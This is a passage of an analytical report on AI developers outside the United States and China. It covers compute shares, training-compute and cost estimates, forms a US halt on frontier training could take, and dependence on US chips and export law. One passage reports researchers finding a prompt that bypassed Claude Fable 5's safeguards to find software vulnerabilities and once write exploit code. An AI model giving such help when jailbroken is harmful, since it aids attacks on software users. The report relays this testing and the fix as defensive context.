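# Frontier-capable AI developers outside the United States and China

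## What counts as frontier-capable, and what a US halt would stop

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's leading AI models. A smaller group of developers elsewhere also trains large general-purpose models from scratch, including Mistral in Paris, Cohere in Toronto, the London base of Google DeepMind, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, and several Japanese, Korean and Indian projects. A developer is frontier-capable if it trains such models and has, or could soon get, the computing power, money and staff to come close to the best current models.

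Whether any of these developers is frontier-capable matters because several proposals to stop the development of superintelligent AI begin with national laws. Such a law in the United States would bind some of these developers, cut off supplies to others and leave the rest unaffected. Which of them could continue depends on who owns them, where their computers are and who sells them new ones.

### How a large model comes about

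A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens, adjusting the parameters after each batch to make the correct token more likely. The pretrained model has absorbed a great deal of information but is awkward to use. Post-training trains it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers usually start by fine-tuning it on worked examples of good answers, then move to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a person or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

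Pretraining took about 73 days of the roughly four-month project to build the Korean model A.X K1, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. The developers pretrained the model on some 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips at first and 1,536 later. They then fine-tuned it on two tracks, merged the resulting models, and applied reinforcement learning. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for any one token, a common design (the "mixture of experts") that saves computation.

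Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Pretraining A.X K1 took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes separate compute. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book, which takes the same work however many people read it, and inference to printing copies, which takes more work as the readership grows.

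Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would supply the same computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's stock had passed 15 million by January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City uses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the total at 17.1 million, after growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

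A frontier model has general capability at or near the best available at the time, so it loses the label when better models appear, often within months. An open-weight model's developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. The consortium behind A.X K1 released it this way, under a licence that permits commercial use. Nobody can recall published weights, and every copy would keep working after a halt on training.

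### Where the compute is

According to the OECD.AI article, the United States had nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute in October 2025, China had 15% and Europe had 5%. The article describes the American share as belonging to American firms. Epoch AI, a research institute that counts chips and data centres, found the same American and Chinese shares in May 2025 by sorting computing clusters by the country they are in. Clusters are usually in the same country as their owners. When they aren't, who has to stop depends on whether the halt is worded to cover clusters by owner or by location.

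According to a newer count on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, dated 27 October 2026 and based on customs records, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the chips by number but relies heavily on weaker ones. China's apparent fall from 15% to 10% of computing power may reflect the change of method more than a real decline. All these shares are estimates with wide margins of error. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

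The rest of the world's 18% share of Stanford's figure of 17.1 million H100-equivalents is about three million. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than four million at the end of 2025, so the rest of the world has, in total, nearly the computing power of three leading American laboratories. But each of those three can use a large block of chips for a single training run, while the chips elsewhere are spread among supercomputing centres, commercial clouds and company data centres in many countries, and a good part of them are busy with inference. Some also belong to American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count for the last quarter of 2025, and all five run data centres abroad.

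The size of each site also matters, because frontier training favours many chips in one place. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026, with a total of about 12 million H100-equivalents. Europe is building from a low base. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects around 2 gigawatts of AI data centres there by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, assuming companies and governments build most of what they have announced.

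Chips show what a country could train, but the training that developers have actually done is distributed even more unevenly. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute of the notable models in Epoch AI's database for each year and finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all of it. The total leaves out models with no compute estimate, so it probably misses some work elsewhere, but it would have to miss a great deal to change that conclusion.

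### Three kinds of developer

For a question about American law, the useful way to sort the developers outside the two countries is by who can give them orders.

Mistral and Cohere have some American investors but no parent company, so a US ban on American firms would not apply to them directly.

Google DeepMind is owned by Alphabet, Google's Californian parent company, but much of its staff works in London. Epoch AI's best guess is that it uses slightly under half of Google's total compute, which would give it far more than any other developer on the list. The wording of a ban would also affect its position more than any other developer's.

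The remaining developers are state-backed laboratories. TII belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, and the Korean consortia work under a programme of South Korea's science ministry. These laboratories build models as part of what governments call sovereign AI, which CNAS defines as government-backed projects that serve a stated national strategic interest and draw on substantial public investment in domestic compute, models or data. Most of the 185 projects in the CNAS index concern infrastructure. Most countries that pursue a model adapt another developer's open-weight model, which does not make them frontier-capable. As of June 2026, 21 projects were training models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024, and CNAS classes all 21 as below the frontier.

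These kinds overlap a little. The ministry funds the A.X K1 project, for instance, but SK Telecom, a private company, leads it and bought the chips itself.

How close do any of them come? Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, needed an answer in order to choose their sample. They wanted jurisdictions that carry weight in AI regulation but host no frontier developer, and they borrowed their line from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A jurisdiction passes as having no frontier developer if, as of 30 July 2026 and on published third-party estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at or above that line. France, Canada, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates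 all pass. Schwab and colleagues call France and Canada boundary cases, because Mistral and Cohere do train and release general-purpose models, but both companies fall below 10²⁶ on estimated compute. (The European Union's AI Act has a lower line for a related purpose: it presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵.)

By this measure A.X K1 falls short by a factor of about fifty.

Outsiders can apply the test even though companies publish little, but the results depend on some choices. Britain is listed as having no frontier developer only if Google DeepMind counts as part of its American parent. That is sensible for a study of who can regulate whom, but less helpful for a study of who could continue after a US halt. Compute is also only a proxy for capability. The OECD.AI article credits both the Chinese company DeepSeek and Mistral with performance comparable to leading models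 at lower cost, and Stanford HAI notes that the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. These benchmarks don't measure general capability, and a small model can score well on a test its developers had in mind. Still, a developer below 10²⁶ is not necessarily far behind in capability. The threshold is better evidence of how much compute a developer has assembled for one model than of how good the model is.

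### Why anyone asks

The question of who could carry on after a US halt comes from plans to prevent superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

One such plan is *A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI. It starts from the premise that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and proposes a response meant to last at least 20 years. Phase 0, "Safety", is a set of institutions, laws and policies for countries to adopt immediately, to stop anyone from developing AI that people cannot control. One measure forbids AIs from improving other AIs. To exempt ordinary software, the ban covers only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by programmers. These include nearly all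 of today's useful AI systems. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions to keep the controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or a rogue developer. Phase 2, "Flourishing", focuses on the science of building powerful AI that stays under human control.

ControlAI expects Phase 0, if governments execute it correctly, to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. This would require every country with a capable developer to act. ControlAI wants a coordinated response and does not propose that the United States stop alone, but each parliament legislates separately, and the group's own campaign works country by country. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* offers national policy briefs with measures that a government can take immediately, such as a ban on the deliberate development of superintelligence, along with draft bills for Britain and the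 United States. Some countries would therefore stop before others, and the interval between the first national ban and a working international regime might be long.

Current law in the other countries would do little to restrain developers during that interval. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the AI provisions they mapped are in binding law, and that none of the jurisdictions they covered outside the European Union legally requires model developers even to evaluate their models. As things stand, a laboratory in Abu Dhabi or Toronto that wanted to continue after a US halt would mostly need chips and money rather than permission.

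The number of developers who matter also depends on how much compute dangerous progress requires. If it takes hundreds of thousands of chips at a few sites, inspectors can find the sites and the list of candidates is short. Better algorithms would lengthen the list by letting smaller developers do what only large ones could do before.

### Three forms of a US halt

A US halt on frontier AI could take the form of several quite different laws. All of them would halt training, but American companies could keep selling access to their existing models. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether reinforcement learning on an existing model counts as training. If it doesn't, a good deal of progress could continue during the halt.

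A halt on US soil would ban only frontier training inside the United States. Going by Epoch AI's figures, it would take nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute out of frontier training. American companies could still train in their data centres abroad and build more of them. Google DeepMind could continue from London to the extent that Google has enough machines outside the United States. A foreign developer that rents its chips in America would have to move its training to another country.

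A halt on US companies would bind them and their subsidiaries wherever they operate, so Google DeepMind would stop as well. Mistral, Cohere, TII and the Korean developers would not. They could still buy Nvidia's chips and rent capacity from American cloud companies, which would suddenly have a lot of it to spare. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has each party prohibit such work "within their borders and jurisdictions", which combines restrictions based on location and ownership. A national law might include only one of these.

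A halt with a supply cut combines the ban on US companies with an end to exports of American AI chips, cloud computing and model access. It is the only form of halt that would affect the independent companies and the state-backed laboratories, but it would do so slowly because the chips already in their data centres would keep running. Normally, a developer with a fixed stock of chips falls behind fast because world compute more than triples each year. Under a halt, American models would stop improving, so a developer abroad could keep catching up with them using its existing hardware, while China continued to advance the frontier.

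## The compute and money that a frontier model takes

How far a developer could get with the chips it already has depends on how much computation a frontier model takes. Most companies keep that number secret, so outsiders estimate it either from the size of the model and its training data or from the machines used to train it.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The estimate from the model is the rule of thumb behind the figure for A.X K1:

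training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs two operations per active parameter: it multiplies by the parameter and adds the result to a running total. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. This rule of about six operations per active parameter per token leaves out some smaller computations. It also fits reinforcement learning poorly, because there the model generates a lot of text that never goes through the backward step.

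The estimate from the machines needs no knowledge of the data:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is often only 30 to 40 per cent, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Peak speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles peak speed but reduces precision.

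Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent by the H100's peak 8-bit speed, 1,979 trillion operations per second. It counts a GB200, one of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips, as 2.53 H100s. A GB200 therefore peaks at about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and at half that, 2.5 × 10¹⁵, in 16-bit, which gives a more cautious estimate.

### A worked example: Mistral Large 4

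Mistral launched a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026. According to the company's announcement, the model has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gives the number of chips as 4,000, presumably rounded, and adds the duration, "roughly two months". With 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and 60 days (5.2 million seconds), the hardware formula gives:

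3,800 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Using 4,000 chips instead changes the answer by 5%, but the less certain inputs matter more. "Roughly two months" could mean 50 days or 70, which would put the result anywhere from 1.6 to 2.3 × 10²⁵. If Mistral trained in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips' peak speed would double and the total could approach 4 × 10²⁵, though training runs usually achieve a smaller share of the 8-bit peak.

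The figure of 2 × 10²⁵ operations is a little hard to reconcile with the token formula. To use that much compute, a model with 49 billion active parameters would have to train on about 68 trillion tokens, almost seven times as many as A.X K1 trained on. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) counts 52 billion active parameters by including the embedding and output layers, which lowers the requirement to 64 trillion tokens. Training on 20 trillion tokens would take only 6 × 10²⁴ operations by the same formula.

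Mistral may have used a very large dataset, since the training text covered more than 160 languages. Utilisation may instead have been well below 40%, which would not be surprising in a model that sends each token to 4 of 128 "experts" spread over many chips. Part of the two months may also have been spent on something other than pretraining. So 2 × 10²⁵ is a fair central estimate, but the true figure could be a third of that or twice as much.

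Mistral ran three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the release of the weights at the end of October. On the same chips, that would add at most a third to the training compute, and probably much less, because generating text leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. None of these adjustments brings Large 4 to 10²⁶.

### What 10²⁶ operations would take

Mistral's next hardware expansion would provide enough compute. CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs* describes a site near Paris for 13,800 GB300 chips, a later Grace Blackwell model. Mistral expected the site to open in the second quarter of 2026. Under the same assumptions as before, all 13,800 chips working on one model for 90 days would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The 3,800 chips used for Large 4 would need almost eleven months to do as much.

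Renting the chips for such a run is surprisingly cheap. In an August 2025 survey cited by Epoch AI, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the rent at $3.96 an hour for a GB300 and $3.30 for a GB200. The 90-day run would take 30 million chip-hours and cost about $120 million. At the same price, Large 4's main run would cost about $20 million. These estimates use prices more than a year old and exclude staff, data and failed attempts.

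In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point that day and said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. One quarter's work at a single site near Paris could therefore match the training compute of several models that were among the best in the world when they came out.

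The same compute would not necessarily produce the same model. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish as saying that many of the recent gains came from better algorithms rather than more compute, and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Anthropic can't see its competitors' data, so the comparison is partly a guess. But if it is right, a developer that uses 10²⁶ operations with ordinary methods gets a weaker model than Anthropic would with the same compute.

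*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it does not leave out a large second stage of training. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, which may be the models that matter most. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is compatible with higher figures for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. Nesov supposes about 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0, the version from June 2026, and estimates that methods discovered since then would let a developer reach the same level with about 10²⁶. These are an outsider's inferences from prices and published charts, and Nesov's earlier guess for the smaller Opus models now looks several times too high. I would not rely on the exact numbers, but an estimate of one to three times 10²⁶ for a model at the level of the best public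 ones is hard to improve on.

The disclosure also weakens the case for 10²⁶ as a legal threshold. Anthropic called it a starting point when it supported California's Senate Bill 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ because the higher threshold misses some capable models. Schwab and colleagues used 10²⁶ to decide which countries host no frontier developer, but most of the year's Claude models would fall on the same side of that threshold as Mistral Large 4.

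### Why one run does not make a laboratory

The leading laboratories spend many times $120 million on research for each model they release. If $120 million were enough to develop a frontier model, dozens of companies and most governments could afford one.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives the clearest view of this spending. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of the compute spending went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Research and development therefore took at least about $4.5 billion in six months. At the rental prices above, a run of 10²⁶ operations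 would cost less than 3% of that.

At OpenAI, too, the final training run is a small part of the computing that goes into research and development. Epoch AI estimates that research and development took about half of the company's compute spending in 2025, equivalent to about 900,000 H100s at the end of the year. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform about 10²⁸ operations in a year, enough for a hundred training runs of 10²⁶. Real research uses chips less efficiently than a long pretraining run, so this somewhat overstates the total.

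Much of the rest goes into experiments. Researchers can't tell whether a new architecture, data mixture or training method will help at full size, so they try it on a series of small models and extrapolate. Most ideas fail, and some that work on small models don't work on large ones. Large runs go wrong too. When training becomes unstable, or the team discovers a fault in the data weeks into a run, they have to go back to an earlier copy of the model or start again.

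Reinforcement learning on programming tasks needs ordinary computers as well, to run and test every solution the model writes. Laboratories also use existing models to write or clean training text (synthetic data), which means running a large model over billions of words before training the new one. Evaluation also uses compute, as do AI agents that do research themselves, increasingly so. Anthropic estimated that such AI-driven work took about 12% of its research compute during one week in July 2026, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

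There is no standard way yet to break down a laboratory's compute by use. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose separating it into serving customers, checking for misuse, internal use of models, research that improves capabilities, other research, and idle chips. Idle chips are easy to overlook, but a large cluster has spares, broken chips and new racks that nobody has switched on. A country that counts every chip within its borders as available for training will overestimate how much training it can do.

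Serving customers takes chips away from research, but it also brings in money to pay for chips. An independent company generally needs that money, while a state-backed laboratory could do without customers and put nearly all its compute into research as long as its government kept funding it.

A developer that follows the leaders can skip some of this work. Published papers and open-weight models show which designs succeed, which helps it avoid many failed experiments. Companies disclose less about data and reinforcement learning, so the saving is hard to measure.

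### What the leaders have and spend

Epoch AI estimates the compute that each leading laboratory uses, including chips it rents. Its central estimates, in H100-equivalents, show how quickly the stocks grew in a single year:

| Laboratory | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
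| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |

The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable, because the company disclosed its electrical capacity and a separate calculation from its cloud bill gives nearly the same answer. The Anthropic estimate is based largely on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and the Google DeepMind estimate on a guess about how Google divides its chips. Even by the lowest estimates, each laboratory has more than twenty times the compute of Mistral's 13,800 chips, which are equivalent to about 35,000 H100s.

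Spending on cloud compute has also risen, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025 at OpenAI, and from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion at Anthropic. Anthropic's $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 may include some items that the earlier figures don't, but it suggests yearly spending of at least $18 billion.

Google gets more compute for its money because it designs its own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates its cost at under $1 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for companies that rented Nvidia chips on long contracts in 2025. A newcomer would pay at least as much as those companies did.

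Forecasts of the cost of a single training run look less secure after Anthropic's disclosure. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the most expensive run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. At the rental prices above, $1.1 billion buys about 10²⁷ operations, and most of the year's Claude models used less than a tenth of that. Anthropic's largest models may have come closer, and another laboratory may have trained something that large. The paper also projected that the leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. The cluster's cost is the better guide for a laboratory that wants to stay at the frontier, because the laboratory has to pay for experiments as well as the final run.

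Investors and customers have covered these costs so far. In November 2026, Anthropic planned to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise roughly $56 billion to $63 billion before fees (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Downing puts Anthropic's contracts for AI chips at $800 billion.

Large technology companies build the data centres that the laboratories use. Abecassis and colleagues cited expectations that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. For 2026, Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of as much as $740 billion. Some of that pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, but no government outside the United States and China has a programme close to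 that size.

### Two bars: matching the frontier and advancing it

Matching today's frontier means training a model about as good as the best one the public can use. The final training run would take roughly 1 to 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose that a follower needs another ten times as much compute for experiments, failed runs and synthetic data, which is much less than the leaders appear to use. At the lower end, the total would require about 35,000 Grace Blackwell chips for a year, which would cost $1.2 billion to rent. At the upper end, it would require about 100,000 chips and $3.6 billion. These figures exclude salaries, and people who know how to do the work are hard to find. Several governments and a few companies outside the United States and China could afford this.

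The target is also somewhat higher than the public models suggest. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the last is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A developer that caught up with Fable 5.2 would still be behind what an American laboratory already had when a halt began.

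Advancing the frontier year after year costs far more. Judging by Anthropic and OpenAI, it takes around a million H100-equivalents and about $10 billion a year for research compute alone, and both figures are growing several-fold each year. Abecassis and colleagues argue that no single mid-sized country could sustain a frontier programme on domestic compute without something like a wartime economy. That seems too strong for one year's bill, because $18 billion is roughly 0.5% of France's annual output. But their argument would start to look reasonable if the bill kept growing as fast as Anthropic's did in 2025, since it would pass $130 billion within two years, or about 4% of French output.

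Growth at that rate can't last long anywhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Laboratories' compute can grow faster than the world's supply only while other users hold a large share of it. After that, it can grow only as fast as chip factories expand the supply.

Part of the expense also comes from rivalry, because each American laboratory would be overtaken by the others if it spent less. If those laboratories were halted, a developer elsewhere could advance the frontier more slowly and for less money, although Chinese competition would remain. Better algorithms might lower the cost further. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. A developer with a modest cluster and a very good model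 to do its research could then make more progress than its number of chips would suggest. Under a halt, the best models for that work might still be American.

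## What developers elsewhere depend on the United States for

A developer in Paris or Seoul gets its chips, the software that runs them and the best American models from the United States. It often gets rented computing too, and sometimes investment. A cut-off would stop some of these within hours, while others would take years to run down.

### How common the dependence is

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) gives the widest count of sovereign AI projects, excluding those of the United States and China. The projects date from 2023 onwards and span 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). In the August 2026 update, 59% of the 185 projects concern infrastructure, 32% models and 9% data.

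More than three fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose at least one foreign partner. Four fifths of those involve a US company, so about half of all the projects have a disclosed US partner. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

These figures are probably too low. The entry for A.X K1 lists only its eleven Korean partners, although the developers trained the model on Nvidia chips. Some entries for planned data centres don't specify any chips. Missing information may also explain why Nvidia's share is lower than the 52% that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives for the index's first edition. About half of the projects added since January disclose no foreign partner, and a newly announced project may not have chosen a supplier yet. *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research's Sovereign AI LLM Index* (Einstein, 2026) puts Nvidia's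 share far higher in an index limited to language models.

The CNAS percentages also ignore size. A $4.2 million cluster at the University of Cape Town counts as much as Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of all disclosed investment, but CNAS cautions that these totals mix announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent. The sources often don't make clear which is which, so the totals don't show how much countries have built.

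### Access to American models

Developers everywhere use American models to write code and help with research. Some also use them to produce synthetic training data, although the American companies' terms generally forbid using the output to train competing models. In June 2026, the US government quickly cut off foreign users' access to two of these models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so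 it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Amazon researchers had found a prompt that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case write code to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but it also trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, instead of just waiting for the government to back down.

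The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day. It had already let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on 26 June, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign partners had to wait for further approval.

The US government can cut off foreign users of a hosted model in one evening, with no new law and no warning. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, told Fortune (2026) that this was a possibility "almost nobody took seriously until this weekend". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, called it a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

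The practical damage to a foreign laboratory would have been small, however, because it could fall back on a slightly weaker tool. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online, and the order did not cover other companies' models. If a halt came with a supply cut that closed every American model to foreigners, the laboratory would have to rely on its own models and open-weight ones.

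It is also unclear whether the government could repeat the order on the same legal basis. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export rules, had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server, without downloading it, is not an export. According to it-daily's *After Claude Fable 5 Ban*, the order relied on 4E091, an export category for the weights of AI models. In its statement, Anthropic mentions only "national security authorities", and no official source has confirmed the report. If the report is right, the government relied on a category from a rule it had promised not to enforce. The government abolished that category in November.

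### Cloud computing and investment

A developer that rents chips from Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle could lose access to them as quickly as it could lose access to a model. It might also lose its data and partly trained models unless it keeps copies elsewhere. With copies, it could resume work on another company's machines, such as those of Nebius in Amsterdam, if enough chips were available.

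Keeping the machines in the country gives little protection if an American company runs them. Oracle operates Abu Dhabi's government cloud, which has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in the emirate and comes with a promise that sensitive data will stay there. A US government order to Oracle would stop the service until local engineers could take over the machines, if the contract and the software allowed it.

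Export law gives Washington less control over cloud services than over chips. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House of Representatives has voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, aimed at Chinese customers, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. For a general halt to frontier training, Congress could forbid American cloud companies to sell computing for it, since those companies must obey American law wherever their machines are.

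A developer would lose American investment more slowly. The United States already restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies, and Congress or the Treasury could write similar rules for other countries. A developer would keep the money it had already raised but lose American buyers for its next round of shares. That would matter a good deal to a company that spends more than it earns, but very little to a laboratory funded by a Gulf government. Full financial sanctions would hurt much more, because foreign banks that need dollars would also avoid the developer. Washington has so far used those sanctions against adversaries rather than French or Canadian companies.

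### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of the world's AI chips in California, and TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan. A chip can go from a Taiwanese factory to a French data centre without entering the United States and still fall under American export law.

The Export Administration Regulations cover American goods wherever they are, and foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25%. The foreign direct product rule extends the regulations to a foreign-made item, even one with no American components, if it is made directly from certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology.

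American export rules cover almost all chipmaking, because every leading factory uses machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and most designers of advanced chips use software from Synopsys or Cadence. The Compute Law Blog gives the example of a chip that needs an American licence because TSMC makes it with American design software for a Chinese customer. A chip designed by a French company and made by TSMC would fall under the same law. The rule for AI chips applies worldwide, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deliberately kept that scope when it rewrote the regulations in November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

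Foreign companies comply with the rule because Washington could otherwise cut off their supplies of American tools and software. American inspectors can't search a factory in Taiwan, but TSMC would be risking its entire business if it broke the rule to fill one customer's order.

### Who needs a licence now

A chip can fall under American export law without needing a licence. That depends on the destination and on who owns the buyer.

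The Biden administration wanted a worldwide licence requirement. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers and, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, also controlled the weights of closed AI models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. The Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026.

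In between, BIS enforced the chip licence requirement only for certain groups of countries and for companies, wherever they operated, with a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The November rule makes that practice formal law and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks too many chips could be diverted from them to China. Companies with American parents can still ship chips to their own operations in those five countries without a licence if the exporter files reports.

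A developer in France, Britain, Canada, Japan or South Korea can buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence if it has no Chinese parent company and does not supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

Terms in the Gulf are more complicated. Since 10 July 2026, UAE government agencies and approved companies have needed no licence, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The exemption for agencies does not cover government-owned corporations. Two Emirati AI companies are on the approved list, but they must apply to stay on it if they have not become US companies by 6 April 2027. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, as do buyers in Saudi Arabia, which has long been in one of the restricted groups and gained nothing from the UAE rule.

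All this could change quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) allows the Secretary of Commerce to add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Export rules of this kind need no advance notice or public comment. The November rule took effect on the day it was published, with a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already in transit. An administration could stop chip sales to France faster than Congress could pass a law to halt training in the United States.

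### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's chips had been renting them in other countries, which was often legal under the American position on cloud computing. The new rule blocks most of this access by regulating the chips in the data centre rather than the rental service.

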